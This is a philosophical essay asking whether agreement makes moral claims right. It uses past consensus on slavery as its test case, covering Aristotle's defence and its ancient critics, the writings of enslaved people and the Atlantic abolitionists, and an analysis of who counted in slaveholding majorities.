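# Past moral errors and whether human agreement makes something right

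## What it means for agreement to make something right

Slavery and the legal subordination of women once had wide approval in many of the societies that practised them, as did bans on interracial marriage in some places. Most people now judge these practices wrong. A past consensus error is a judgment that a society once widely shared and that people now widely regard as mistaken. Philosophers use such errors to test the theory that a moral claim is correct because people agree on it.

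Suppose most people in a society approve of slavery. Does their approval make slavery right there? A visitor to the website AskPhilosophers came close to answering yes, writing that slavery and sexism had been "morally correct" some centuries ago and asking whether the change was a subject for philosophers or for social historians. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2007) replied that slavery was never morally correct and that, at most, people generally thought it was, just as they once thought the earth was the centre of the universe.

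The argument relies heavily on that comparison, and a defender of agreement would choose a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses the example of a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone believes, so everyone could be wrong about its composition. But if everyone thought it was worth more than $1,000, it would be. The question about slavery is whether rightness depends on what people think, as the diamond's price does, or is independent of it, as its composition is.

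### Two readings of one survey

Suppose a researcher surveys the slaveholding society and finds that 80% of its members approve of slavery. Two people can accept that figure and still disagree about what it means.

On the **constitutive view**, a moral claim is correct because people agree on it, so the agreeing group cannot be mistaken and the survey's 80% agreement settles the matter. On the **evidential view**, agreement is at most fallible evidence of what is correct. The 80% might be decent evidence if the people surveyed had thought hard and had nothing to gain from their answer, but it would be poor evidence if many of them owned slaves.

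The distinction goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and only those. They disagree about why. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes an action pious, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious already. The philosopher Crispin Wright named this the "Euthyphro Contrast" and described it as a dispute about the "order of determination". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives Wright's general formula for what both sides accept:

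*x* is *F* ↔ *S* judges that *x* is *F*, under certain conditions.

Here *x* is an action, *F* a quality such as rightness, and *S* whoever is judging. The double arrow means only that the two sides of the formula always go together, and leaves open which side determines the other. So Socrates can treat the gods' love as a perfectly reliable sign of piety without its being what makes something pious. The two views differ on whether the group *could* be wrong, even if it never is. On the constitutive view, if the group had approved of something else, that other thing would have been right.

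The constitutive view still allows for some mistakes. In the chapter *Relativism*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan points out that a person can misapply their own society's moral code, much as a native speaker can make a grammatical mistake. But if the code is valid simply because the society accepts it, its basic principles cannot be wrong. "A society cannot have the wrong moral code," Kagan writes, and many relativists are comfortable with that because they think of the rules of a language in the same way. If enough Spanish speakers in Mexico treat a construction as grammatical, then it is grammatical in Mexican Spanish.

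### Whose agreement

"People agree" is not yet a theory. Somebody has to say which people, and the answer changes what the theory implies about slavery.

The most familiar version counts the **local majority**. According to its simplest form, majority relativism, an act is right in a society if and only if most of its members approve of it. Plato's *Theaetetus* (1921) contains an early relative of this idea. Speaking for the dead sophist Protagoras, Socrates says that whatever seems right to a state really is right for it, "so long as it believes it to be so". On this view, a wise speaker can replace a state's opinion with a better one, but not a truer one. As Plato has Socrates report the doctrine, "no citizen and no state is wiser than another" on questions of justice, but one state can judge better than another which laws will benefit it. A slaveholding state could therefore be mistaken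 in thinking that slavery made it rich, but not in thinking that slavery was just.

Socrates replies that if every opinion is true for whoever holds it, as Protagoras claims, then Protagoras must accept as true the opinion that he is wrong, and the people who hold that opinion far outnumber him. This reply works best against a doctrine about all truth. Someone who ties only *moral* truth to agreement can say that the theory is not itself a moral judgment, so its truth does not depend on agreement.

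The local version returned with modern anthropology and sociology. The American sociologist William Graham Sumner titled one chapter of *Folkways* (1906) "The mores can make anything right and prevent condemnation of anything". Mores are a society's settled customs. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict called morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits" (quoted on the University of Maryland's *Ruth Benedict* page). In 1947 the American Anthropological Association told the United Nations commission working on human rights that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". Many of the association's members disagreed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*.

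Under the local version, judgments about the historical cases depend heavily on how much agreement is required and who belongs to the society. Kagan thinks a large enough majority will do, since grammar does not require unanimity either, but nobody has said how large that majority must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) points out that people belong to many groups at once, by religion, nationality, ethnicity and so on, and that choosing the relevant group is itself a moral question. In a slave society, counting the enslaved may change whether there is enough agreement.

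A second version counts the agreement of **everyone now alive**. The Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio took a similar view in lectures and essays on human rights. According to Isler Soto (2022), in *Crítica al fideísmo de los derechos humanos de Norberto Bobbio*, Bobbio considered three ways to ground a value: in a constant fact such as human nature, in self-evidence, or in general acceptance during a given period. He rejected the first two because people have understood human nature in incompatible ways, and what one age finds self-evident another does not. He thought consensus was the only foundation anyone could prove as a matter of fact, and he found it in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Isler Soto objects that Bobbio overestimated how far the signatories agreed, and that he committed the naturalistic fallacy by inferring what people ought to accept from what they do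 accept.

There is also a wobble in Bobbio's own wording. Bobbio wrote that when most governments agree on a declaration, this is a *sign* that they have found good reasons for it. That is the evidential view. If the governments had good reasons, the reasons support the rights, and the agreement only reports that the reasons exist. (It is also an agreement among governments, which is not the same thing as an agreement among everyone alive.)

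Another version would count **everyone who ever lived**. Kagan notes that a theorist who grounds morality in human attitudes could take all humans, or even all rational beings, as the relevant minds. Counting the dead would remove the privilege the second version gives the present, but it would also make the wrongness of slavery depend on a tally that nobody can take. If past approvers outnumbered everyone else, slavery would be right even today.

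In the last version, rightness depends on what **people reasoning under better conditions** would agree on, for example if they were fully informed and perfectly rational, and not on anyone's actual opinion. Some philosophers put this in terms of feeling. *Response Dependence*, whose author rejects their position, describes it as the view that an action is right or wrong according to the emotion or desire it would cause in a human observer under ideal conditions.

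This idea depends on what "better conditions" means, and Wright found that hard to specify for moral judgments. It is easy for colour. An object is red if a normal, attentive observer would judge it red in good light, such as outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day, and one can describe that observer and that light without first knowing which things are red. Wright tried to do the same for the moral judgment that a remark of Jones's was "culpably insensitive". The judge must examine Jones's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no error of fact or logic, pay full attention, and be a "morally-suitable subject", someone who accepts the right moral principles. But one can't identify such a person without already knowing which principles are right, and the judge's verdict was supposed to determine that.

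A slaveholder might know every relevant fact, reason without error, and still approve of slavery. If that person's approval counts, ideal agreement may fail to condemn slavery. If it doesn't count because the person has bad values, then those values were bad before any agreement, and the agreement doesn't explain why slavery is wrong. Constructivists hope to avoid this problem by describing the conditions for ideal agreement without referring to correct moral views, and the success of their account depends largely on whether they can.

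### The argument from slavery

The historical cases bear on these versions through a short argument:

1. If agreement makes a practice right, then a practice was right wherever it had agreement.
2. Slavery had agreement in some societies.
3. Slavery was not right in those societies.
4. So agreement does not make a practice right.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. If agreement makes a practice right, then by step 1 slavery was right wherever there was agreement on it. By step 2, there were such places, so slavery was right in them, which contradicts step 3. Anyone who accepts the first three steps must therefore reject the claim that agreement makes a practice right, even if only one society ever agreed on slavery. But "agreement" must mean the same thing throughout. If it means agreement among all the members of a society in step 1 and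 only among its free men in step 2, the conclusion does not follow.

The slavery argument against the constitutive view also differs from Socrates' argument. Socrates granted that the gods' love and piety always go together and disputed only which explains the other. If the slavery argument succeeds, agreement and rightness do not always go together, so the question of which explains the other does not arise.

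Since the form is valid, a defender of agreement has to deny a premise or change the version of the theory.

One reply challenges step 2 by denying that there was agreement. Societies contain dissenters, and the usual evidence of what "a society" thought comes disproportionately from people with the power to write and legislate. The reply may well be correct about particular places, which is why the historical record matters. But anyone who uses it to defend the constitutive view concedes that slavery *would* have been right if there had been agreement. Someone who thinks slavery would have been wrong even then rejects the constitutive view.

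**One reply denies that anyone can now judge the past.** It targets step 3 and has a bold form and a cautious form. A bold relativist says that slavery was right in those societies by the only standard that applied to them. This implies that a local abolitionist was wrong by definition, an objection called the reformer's dilemma. A cautious critic says only that step 3 is circular, because it relies on the present consensus to condemn an earlier one. The cautious form removes a premise of the argument but doesn't support the constitutive view, because even if nobody can say that slavery was wrong in those societies, it doesn't follow that it was right.

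The defender can **idealise the agreement**, saying that a practice is made right by the agreement people would reach under better conditions. Slaveholding societies had at most actual agreement, so the revised version of step 2 is no longer obviously true. This is probably the most promising of the three replies, but it gives up something that attracted people to the constitutive view, the idea that one could find out what is right by finding out what people think. On the idealised version, the 80% in the survey is only a sign of what those people would think if they were better informed and thought more clearly, and it might be an unreliable one. Defenders of the idealised view and of the evidential view therefore both accept that any actual majority can be wrong.

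### Realism, relativism and constructivism

Nearly every discussion of these replies involves three families of theory. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. For a realist, whether "slavery is wrong" is true does not depend on the norms of the speaker's community.

Majority relativism is a form of *moral relativism*, the view that moral truth or justification depends on a standard that can differ between groups, times or persons. That standard need not be popular opinion. Kagan describes a relativist who holds that the right rules for a society are the ones that would have the best results there, whether or not its members accept them. Such a relativist can say that a slave society was wrong about slavery.

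*Constructivism* is the view that moral truths are whatever follows from a specified standpoint or procedure of practical reasoning. Many constructivists describe the procedure as an agreement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* refers to principles that agents would endorse under "hypothetical or idealized rational deliberation". The appeal, in the words of the entry's abstract (2017), is that moral truths are "independent of our actual judgments" but still have authority over the people they bind.

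It is tempting to think that if the slavery argument succeeds, realism wins. It does not, because several opponents of realism can accept all four steps. A constructivist can, provided the agreement in question is actual agreement. So can an error theorist, who thinks that moral judgments aim at truth and always miss it because the world contains no moral properties. Step 3 says only that slavery was *not right*, and to an error theorist nothing is right. (Nothing is wrong either, so the error theorist accepts the argument while rejecting the conviction that leads most people to it.)

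Noncognitivists, who think that moral judgments do not aim at truth, are in a more awkward position. A. J. Ayer held that "Stealing money is wrong" expresses disapproval, as if one said "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of voice. A noncognitivist can share the disapproval of slavery behind step 3, but then has to explain how an expression of feeling can be a premise in a valid argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this kind of problem as a serious burden for noncognitivism, but it does not directly support realism.

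Wright argued that moral qualities do not depend on judgment in the way colours do, but also denied that they resemble shape or mass, because nobody has a plausible account of how moral facts could act on the mind as shapes do. Even if moral realism were true, it would not guarantee that anyone's moral opinions are correct. If moral facts do not depend on what people think, everyone can be mistaken about them, including the people who now agree that slavery was wrong.

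## Ancient slavery: Aristotle's defence and the critics he answered

Slavery existed throughout the ancient Greek world, and nearly all free Greeks took it for granted, so Greece looks like the easiest place to prove step 2 of the argument from slavery, that slavery had agreement in some societies. But Aristotle, the most influential Greek philosopher, wrote his defence of slavery in reply to people who thought it unjust, and his defence does not cover all the slavery his contemporaries practised.

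The philosopher Bernard Williams (1993), in *Shame and Necessity*, describes how closely free people and slaves could live in Athens. Building accounts for the Erechtheum, a temple on the Acropolis, list 86 workmen, of whom 24 were citizens, 42 resident foreigners and 20 slaves, and those on a daily wage all earned the same. Yet slaves were property. Their owners could beat them or use them sexually, and the courts accepted their evidence only if it came from torture. An enemy could capture a free person and sell them into slavery, and an owner could free a slave. Greeks could therefore see that chance often decided who was a slave.

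### Aristotle's argument

Before Aristotle defends slavery in *The Politics*, he reports the view of some unnamed critics that owning slaves is against nature (Book I, chapter 3). They hold that slaves and free people differ only by convention, not by nature, and that slavery is unjust because it rests on force.

Aristotle's reply starts from the household, which needs tools. He regards a slave as a living tool who belongs wholly to the master. He allows that masters would not need slaves if tools could work on command or see for themselves what needed doing. Since tools can't, somebody has to do the work. He also thinks that human beings naturally live in city-states and that city-states depend on this work, so he can already say that it is natural for there to be slaves.

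That does not settle who the slaves should be, and Williams shows why the gap was serious for Aristotle. In Aristotle's physics, natural movement is the opposite of forced movement: a stone falls by nature and rises only if something throws it. Anyone capable of a free life would resist slavery, so only force could keep that person in it, which would make slavery unnatural for that person. If this is true of everybody, then it is natural that someone should be a slave, but there is nobody for whom it is natural. Williams compares the result to what logicians call an omega-inconsistent theory. Such a theory proves that some number has a property *P*, and also proves of each number in turn that it lacks *P*:

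∃*n* *P*(*n*), but also ¬*P*(0), ¬*P*(1), ¬*P*(2), …

(The comparison is rough. There are only finitely many people, so in their case the contradiction would be outright.)

Aristotle's defence therefore depends on there being people for whom slavery is not contrary to nature, and in chapter 5 he says that there are. He finds ruling and being ruled everywhere in nature. The soul rules the body, for example, and people rule tame animals, which are safer as a result. He thinks that when two people differ as much as soul and body do, the inferior one is better off under a master. Aristotle's natural slave can follow reason in someone else but does not possess it. He concludes that slavery is, in Benjamin Jowett's translation, "both expedient and right" for such people.

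When Aristotle calls slavery "expedient", he means that it benefits both master and slave. He thinks the master has the foresight to make plans and the slave has the body to carry them out, so they share an interest and can even be friends. He adds that this is true only where the relation is natural, and that the opposite is true where it rests on law and force.

Aristotle's account makes it hard to tell who the natural slaves are. He likens them to domestic animals, but as Williams points out, they can interpret instructions and have better or worse characters. Aristotle says that nature means to give slaves strong bodies for labour and free men upright ones, but he admits that the opposite often happens and that the quality of a soul is harder to see than that of a body. So even a buyer who accepted the theory could not have used it to identify a natural slave.

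In chapter 6, Aristotle concedes that his critics are partly right. Besides slavery by nature, there is slavery by law, which comes from the custom that captives belong to the victors. Aristotle asks, "For what if the cause of the war be unjust?" If capture were enough, people of the highest rank would be slaves whenever an enemy captured and sold them. Greeks avoided this conclusion by refusing to call other Greeks slaves and keeping the word for barbarians, people who did not speak Greek. Aristotle thinks they really meant the natural slave.

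By Aristotle's own argument, some of the people whom Greeks held as slaves should not have been slaves. He never estimates how many, and he doesn't ask anyone to free them. But he gives step 2 only qualified support, because he approves of slavery on a condition that he admits actual practice did not always meet. El Nabolsy, in *Aristotle on Natural Slavery*, treats the theory as ideology in the Marxist sense, which nobody can understand apart from Aristotle's social and economic position. If El Nabolsy is right, then on the evidential view Aristotle's approval is weak evidence that slavery was right, since he had reasons to approve of it whether or not it was.

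### What survives of the opposition

Almost no writing survives from the critics Aristotle answered. One surviving sentence is attributed to Alcidamas, a teacher of rhetoric and pupil of the sophist Gorgias. In Williams's version it reads: "God let everyone set out as free people; nature never made anyone a slave."

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* (Loeb edition, 1926) distinguishes the laws of particular communities from a universal law of nature, and cites a speech by Alcidamas, the *Messenian Oration*, as an example of an appeal to universal law. The manuscripts omit Alcidamas's words, which modern readers know only because a Byzantine commentator quoted them many centuries later in a note on the passage. The rest of the speech is lost. It defended the freedom of the Messenians, a Greek people whom the Spartans had held in serfdom for centuries, so Alcidamas may have been thinking only of Greeks.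 The surviving sentence isn't limited to Greeks, but one sentence is little evidence of what he meant.

The fullest ancient attack on slavery came about seven centuries after Aristotle, from Gregory, bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey. His fourth homily on Ecclesiastes discusses a verse in which the speaker boasts of buying slaves. Pearse (2019) reproduces the passage in English in *A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery*. Gregory argues that God gave human beings authority over animals but not over one another, so a person who buys a slave claims a power that God never granted. He asks what price anyone could put on a being made in God's likeness. He adds that, although the owner has a contract for the purchase, master and slave feel the same pains and pleasures and both turn to dust when they die.

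Hart (2009), in *The 'Whole Humanity'*, writes that no other surviving ancient text condemns slavery as fiercely as Gregory's homily. It is less clear how much Gregory wanted to change. Huffmaster (2019) points out that he neither calls for abolition nor tells his listeners to free their slaves at once. Some scholars, led by Ilaria Ramelli, still read the homily as abolitionist, while others, such as Susanna Elm, read it as a rhetorical exercise or even hypocrisy.

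Gregory shows that someone who grew up among slaveholders could object to owning people at all, not merely to cruel owners or unjust wars. But he is not evidence of what Athenians thought in Aristotle's time, and his argument depended heavily on a doctrine they did not have, that God made humans in his own image.

The opinions of enslaved people are almost entirely missing from the surviving sources. Forsdyke notes in *Slaves and Slavery in Ancient Greece* that most of these sources come from slave-owners. Harris said in a lecture on Greek slavery that the only source from Classical Athens written from a slave's point of view is a letter on a lead sheet, which excavators found in the Athenian marketplace in 1972. In the translation printed in Antigone's *Reading Greek Literature with The Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass* (2021), a young man named Lesis tells his mother and a man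 named Xenocles that he is "perishing from being whipped" in a foundry, and begs them to go to his masters and find him something better.

Lesis complains about his own treatment and offers no opinion on slavery in general. Very few other enslaved Greeks were in a position to leave a text that would last. The record would be about equally empty whether they had all hated slavery or all approved of it, so the lack of texts is almost no evidence for either view.

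### Necessary rather than just

Free Greeks left far more writing, and Williams thinks it shows that most of them accepted slavery without believing it was just. He points to how they talked about becoming a slave. In the *Iliad*, Hector dreads the fall of Troy most because some Greek will lead his wife away to work at another's loom. In Sophocles' *Ajax*, Tekmessa, a captive who was born free, says there is no greater evil than this kind of bad luck. The Greeks treated capture into slavery as a standard example of disaster and thought any rational person would complain of it.

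Williams contrasts this with punishment. Someone who thinks a court has justly imprisoned a thief also thinks the thief has essentially no reason to complain. The Greeks did not think captives were mistaken to complain, as they would have if they had thought slavery just in the same way. But most of them did not call slavery unjust either, because that would have implied that it ought to end, and hardly anyone could see how it might. Williams writes that most people saw slavery as "not just, but necessary".

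Aristotle's own chapter 6 gives some reasons for caution about Williams's reading. Aristotle mentions people who thought that the law of war made enslavement just, and Greeks who kept the word "slave" for barbarians presumably thought that barbarians were suited to slavery. Williams accepts that this prejudice was common but doubts that many people built a theory of natural slavery on it. The scenes he takes from epic and tragedy are also mostly about free people who lose their freedom, and Greeks may have felt less pity for those born into slavery. His reading is probably right about many free Greeks, but nobody can say what percentage.

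If he is right, step 2 is ambiguous. People can *accept* a practice, meaning that they take part in it and can't picture life without it, without *judging that it is right*. Williams thinks people today regard some of their own social arrangements in much this way. Majority relativism requires approval, so if most Greeks merely accepted slavery, the theory does not imply that slavery was right in Greece, and Greece is not a counterexample to it.

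Like anyone who defends the theory by denying step 2, the majority relativist still has to concede that slavery would have been right if most Greeks had approved of it, and Aristotle was trying to persuade them to approve.

The relativist could say instead that acceptance makes a practice right. Greece then becomes a counterexample again, and the theory loses most of its appeal, since people accept many things only because they have no alternative.

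Williams's argument does not rule out a weaker reading of step 2. Whatever free Greeks thought of slavery as an institution, they do not seem to have thought that a farmer who bought a slave did anything wrong. If "right" means only "permissible", then free Greeks widely agreed that owning slaves was right. That agreement did not include the slaves, and it rested partly on the belief that a city could not do without them. Even under the doctrine Plato gives to Protagoras, a majority can be wrong about such a belief, because a city can misjudge what benefits it.

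### Whether the Greeks could have known better

Philosophers also disagree about whether the Greeks could have seen that slavery was wrong. Slote (1982), in *Is Virtue Possible?*, held that the limits of their culture prevented them from seeing it. Michele Moody-Adams replied in *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994) and later in a book. She calls such blindness affected ignorance, which is choosing not to know what one could easily have known. Free Greeks benefited from slavery, so they had good reason not to examine it. She also argues that a culture acts only through the people who carry it on, so it cannot make them unable to see that slavery is wrong. She adds that anyone who can say "there are slaves" can also think "there are no slaves".

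Slote and Moody-Adams both assume that slavery in Greece was wrong, since people can only overlook a wrong that exists. They disagree about how much to blame the people who took part in it. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, insists on distinguishing whether an act is wrong from whether the agent is to blame for it. So excusing the Greeks, as Slote does to some degree, doesn't support the constitutive view. If most Greeks had approved of slavery, a majority relativist would have to say that it wasn't wrong and that there was nothing to excuse.

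If Slote's claim is about all Greeks, it is true only if nobody in that culture could have thought slavery was wrong, but the critics in chapter 3 of the *Politics* did think so. Williams adds that Greeks already knew slavery was arbitrary and rested on force, and that once someone asks whether such a thing is just, it is quite hard to answer yes. It could still be true that *some* Greeks could not have seen that slavery was wrong. Botting (2015), in *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions*, reports a version of this narrower claim from Nigel Pleasants, who thinks that people may be unable to see an institution as something to abolish, even when there are dissident critics around who do.

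Moody-Adams's argument works only if the knowledge was easy to get and people chose not to get it. Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility* (2001), doubts both and uses Aristotle as a test case. Aristotle had every incentive to ignore the case against slavery, yet he stated it, examined it and still reached the wrong conclusion. Benson thinks inability explains this at least as well as wilful ignorance, because slavery kept an aristocrat from seeing much of the evidence of what enslaved people could do.

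That is probably too generous. Aristotle knew that slaves could follow reasoning, and he knew that war enslaved people who did not deserve it. But he seems to have lacked a realistic picture of a city without slaves. He could describe tools that worked by themselves, but, as Benson says, such a fantasy does not help anyone imagine how a society could manage without slaves. Still, it doesn't follow that Aristotle is blameless. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017) argues that even widespread ignorance, including that of ancient slaveholders, is sometimes culpable without any earlier, deliberate wrongdoing behind it.

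Benson's other example is harder for Moody-Adams. He imagines a man born into slavery in Greece who has learned to think of himself as someone else's equipment and who partly believes that slavery is legitimate. It would be unreasonable to demand that he work out for himself that slavery is wrong. If a survey of Athens had counted his approval, then on the constitutive view it would have helped to make his own enslavement right. On the evidential view, his approval is almost no evidence that slavery is right, because his upbringing would have given him that belief whether or not it was true.

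Benson relies mainly on studies of American slavery to argue that such people existed. The words of only one enslaved Athenian survive, and in them he asks his mother to get him out of the foundry.

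## Atlantic slavery: the dissent of enslaved people and who was counted

Traders put about 12.5 million Africans on ships for the Americas between the sixteenth century and the 1860s. Unlike enslaved Athenians, who left almost nothing in writing, enslaved people in the Atlantic world left petitions and books, and in one colony they ended slavery by force. With this record, we can ask whether anything like agreement on slavery remains once we count enslaved people as members of the society.

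Free people did not all accept slavery either. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their local Quaker meeting a written protest against it. They asked whether any of their fellow Quakers would accept such treatment, and whether enslaved people did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as owners had to keep them enslaved. The local meeting thought the matter too weighty to decide and passed it to a regional meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting. The yearly meeting declined to give a judgment, and did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776.

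According to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, most early Protestant colonial projects planned to use free workers, either local people or European immigrants. The European workers insisted on tolerable conditions and died in huge numbers anyway, while enslaved Africans were readily available for purchase. Colonists had therefore imagined a colony without slaves but found it expensive, so it is hard to excuse those Quakers as some philosophers excuse Aristotle, by saying that they could not picture the alternative.

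### Petitions and books

*Transcripts from the "Freedom Petitioners'" Campaign* (Stanton, 2024) collects the papers of a group of Black men in Boston who asked the Massachusetts legislature to abolish slavery. Between 1773 and 1777 they submitted four petitions and a memorial (a formal statement of grievances). The first petition, dated 6 January 1773, carries a single name, "Felix". It says that the enslaved have no property, wives, children, city or country. That April the group sent a circular letter to towns and individual representatives.

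The petition of January 1777 was the first after American independence. Colonial Williamsburg's *Petition From "A Great Number of Negroes" to the Massachusetts House* (2025) notes that it borrows from the Declaration of Independence. The *Petition for Freedom to the Massachusetts Council and House of Representatives* says that the enslaved have a natural right to freedom, which they have "Never forfuted by Any Compact or Agreement whatever" (original spelling). On this view, a person might lose their freedom through their own agreement, but not through an agreement among other people. According to the Zinn Education Project's *Jan. 13, 1777*, at least four of the signers were free and spoke for those who were not. Representatives proposed legislation in response, but slavery in Massachusetts ended only after court cases in the early 1780s.

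In London in 1787, Ottobah Cugoano published *Thoughts and Sentiments*, a book against slavery and the slave trade. Kidnappers had taken him as a boy from what is now Ghana. He argued that anyone who holds a man in slavery without his agreement robs him every day, so the enslaved man has a duty to escape. The British campaign that began that year aimed only to end the slave trade, but Cugoano wanted to end slavery itself. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Tam says this made him an outlier in the movement.

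Olaudah Equiano, who belonged with Cugoano to an abolitionist group called the Sons of Africa, published his *Interesting Narrative* in 1789. In it he told slaveholders that they forced their slaves to live with them in a state of war, and asked whether they dreaded an insurrection every hour. But he had hated being a slave long before he concluded that nobody should own one. About ten years after buying his own freedom, he helped to buy slaves for a plantation in Central America, and he reports in the book that he picked his own countrymen.

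David Walker, a free Black man who sold used clothing in Boston, published his *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World* in 1829. He told Black Americans that they had a right to resist slavery, by killing if necessary. Sailors carried copies south, and several Southern legislatures responded with laws against such writings or against teaching enslaved people to read. Walker acknowledged that not every enslaved person agreed with him, and he was furious about a woman who had helped a slave driver escape from captives who had just broken free.

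### The rising in Saint-Domingue

The French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was the richest sugar producer in the Caribbean. Médéric Moreau de Saint-Méry, a colonial lawyer, put its population around 1789 at 452,000 enslaved people, 40,000 whites and 28,000 free people of colour. By those figures, 87% were enslaved. In August 1791, enslaved people on the northern plain rose up and burned the plantations. French commissioners, who needed soldiers against Spain and Britain, declared emancipation in the colony in 1793, and the government in Paris abolished slavery in all its colonies the next year. Napoleon sent an army to retake control in 1802. It lost, and Haiti declared its independence on 1 January 1804.

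The first months of the Saint-Domingue rising are weaker evidence of a moral judgment against slavery than its outcome suggests. Late in 1791 some rebel leaders offered to send most of their followers back to work in return for freedom for a few people and better conditions for the rest, but the colonial assembly refused. The evidence is much clearer by 1802. When news came that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, another of its colonies, people across Saint-Domingue took up arms again, and many Black officers serving France changed sides.

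### Counting South Carolina and Mississippi

Just before the Civil War, enslaved people outnumbered free people in two American states. The Census Bureau's *1860 Census* sorted inhabitants by colour and by whether they were free. Mississippi had 436,631 enslaved people among about 791,300 inhabitants, or 55%. South Carolina had about 402,400 among 703,600, or 57%.

Far fewer people voted. The American Presidency Project, an archive of election results, records 69,120 votes in Mississippi in the presidential election of 1860, so fewer than 35,000 men, about 4% of the state's population, could have formed a majority. South Carolina held no popular vote for president because its legislature chose the electors. The state restricted the vote by colour until 1867 and kept all women from voting until 1920, according to the Charleston County Public Library.

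Nobody asked the voters of 1860 whether slavery was right. Suppose, as generously as possible to its defenders, that every free person in both states approved of it, and suppose that no enslaved person did. The "majority view" then depends on who counts:

| Who counts | Approval in Mississippi | Approval in South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Voters for president in 1860 | 100% | no popular vote |
| Free adults | 100% | 100% |
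| Everyone | 45% | 43% |

(Counting all adults instead of everyone gives about the same percentages as the last row, provided that adults made up a similar share of the free and the enslaved.)

The last row depends heavily on the assumption about enslaved people. Let *f* be the free share of the population, *p* the share of free people who approve and *q* the share of enslaved people who approve. Then:

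overall approval = *pf* + *q*(1 − *f*)

If every free person approved of slavery, it would have had a majority in Mississippi once more than 9% of enslaved people approved too, and in South Carolina once more than 13% did. If 90% of free people approved, the thresholds would be about 18% and 20%. So for slavery to have lacked a majority in these two states, nearly all enslaved people, not just most, must have rejected it, unless many free people did too. Saint-Domingue is a safer example, because even if every free person there approved, slavery would have had a majority only if more than 42% of enslaved people also approved.

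In the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson, a philosopher who has written at length on abolition, discusses evidence of what enslaved people thought about slavery. In response to slaveholders' claim that their slaves were better off than hired workers in the North, she says that a constant stream of people escaped north, while no stream of free workers went south to ask for enslavement. She adds that enslaved people resisted in countless smaller ways, such as breaking tools or walking off the plantation without a pass.

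This is strong evidence that enslaved people did not want to be slaves. It is less direct evidence that they thought slavery wrong, since a thief may escape from prison without objecting to prisons. Equiano's plantation work shows that a person could object to being enslaved without objecting to slavery itself. The petitions are better evidence because they describe enslavement as unjust, but they came from a few dozen writers in Boston and London, who were not representative of the people in the cotton fields.

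One later piece of evidence about large numbers of people comes from 1867, when Congress made the Southern states register Black men as voters. The Mississippi Secretary of State's *A Bicentennial History of Mississippi* gives 79,176 African American and 58,385 white registrations in that state. South Carolina had 80,379 Black and 47,171 white voters, according to SCIway's *South Carolina African Americans*, and they voted 68,768 to 2,278 to hold a convention to write a new constitution. The result is weak evidence of white opinion, because white leaders had told their supporters to register and then stay at home, hoping to keep turnout below the required half. But the votes in favour must have come mostly from Black men, the great majority of whom had been slaves three years earlier.

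In December 1860, a South Carolina convention of white men voted 169 to 0 to leave the Union, chiefly to protect slavery. Most delegates to the state's 1868 convention were Black, the Equal Justice Initiative notes, and the constitution they wrote guaranteed equal rights. War and emancipation may have changed some minds, but the simplest explanation for the difference is that the two conventions had different delegates.

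Most people in South Carolina, Mississippi or Saint-Domingue, then, probably did not approve of slavery. There was certainly no consensus for it among all the inhabitants.

### Who decides who counts

A majority relativist might welcome these figures. If most people in South Carolina did not approve of slavery, the theory implies that slavery was wrong there, which is the answer people now want. Step 2 of the argument from slavery then fails.

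But it gives that answer in very few places. Across the border in Georgia, 44% of the population was enslaved. If all the free people there approved of slavery, it had a 56% majority even if every enslaved person rejected it, so it would have been right in Georgia and wrong in South Carolina. The answer also changes with the birth rate and the slave trade. According to Trinkley's *South Carolina*, 65% of the people in the colony were enslaved in 1720, whites narrowly outnumbered Black people in 1790, and they no longer did in 1820. If opinion divided by race throughout, slavery in South Carolina was wrong, became right and then became wrong again, although owners kept treating the people they owned in the same way. On this view, an owner could also have helped to make slavery right in his own state by selling slaves to buyers in another.

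The theory also needs an explanation of why enslaved people count as members. South Carolina's voters and legislators did not consider them members, and "Felix" wrote that his people had no country.

If the theory counts only those whom the society recognises as having a say, it implies that slavery was right in South Carolina because slaveholders had the power to exclude the people most likely to object. A legislature facing growing opposition to a practice would also be able to make it right by taking the vote away from its opponents. Many of those who had a say also profited from slavery. *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* reports that 46% of free households in South Carolina and 49% in Mississippi owned slaves.

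The theory could instead count everyone. This is plainly the better rule, but it does not come from agreement. White voters in 1860 would have voted against counting enslaved people, while a vote of everyone would probably have favoured it. Each group would have confirmed its own right to decide, and a theorist who relies only on agreement cannot choose between them. Anyone who says the white voters were wrong to exclude enslaved people is using a moral principle that was correct without those voters' agreement, so at least one moral claim does not depend on what the recognised group thinks.

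The defender's best reply is that membership in a society is a matter of fact. Linguists don't need a moral principle to find out who speaks Spanish in Mexico, and perhaps a society consists of everyone who lives under its rules, as enslaved people obviously did.

This reply addresses who belongs to a society, but not why each member's approval should count equally. Many slaveholders denied that it should. The reply also leaves out people outside a society who are harmed by it. Villagers in West Africa did not live under the rules of Britain or South Carolina before their capture. If the relevant society was Britain, their objection to the slave trade did not count until they had been captured.

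The evidential view needs no rule about who counts as a member, because on this view the weight of a person's judgment depends on how reliable it is likely to be. Enslaved people knew things about slavery that their owners did not know, or did not want to know. They also had an interest in the question, as a defender of slavery could point out. But what slavery does to the people it holds is a large part of what makes it wrong, so their interest was also a source of evidence, while the owners' profit was not evidence that slavery was just.

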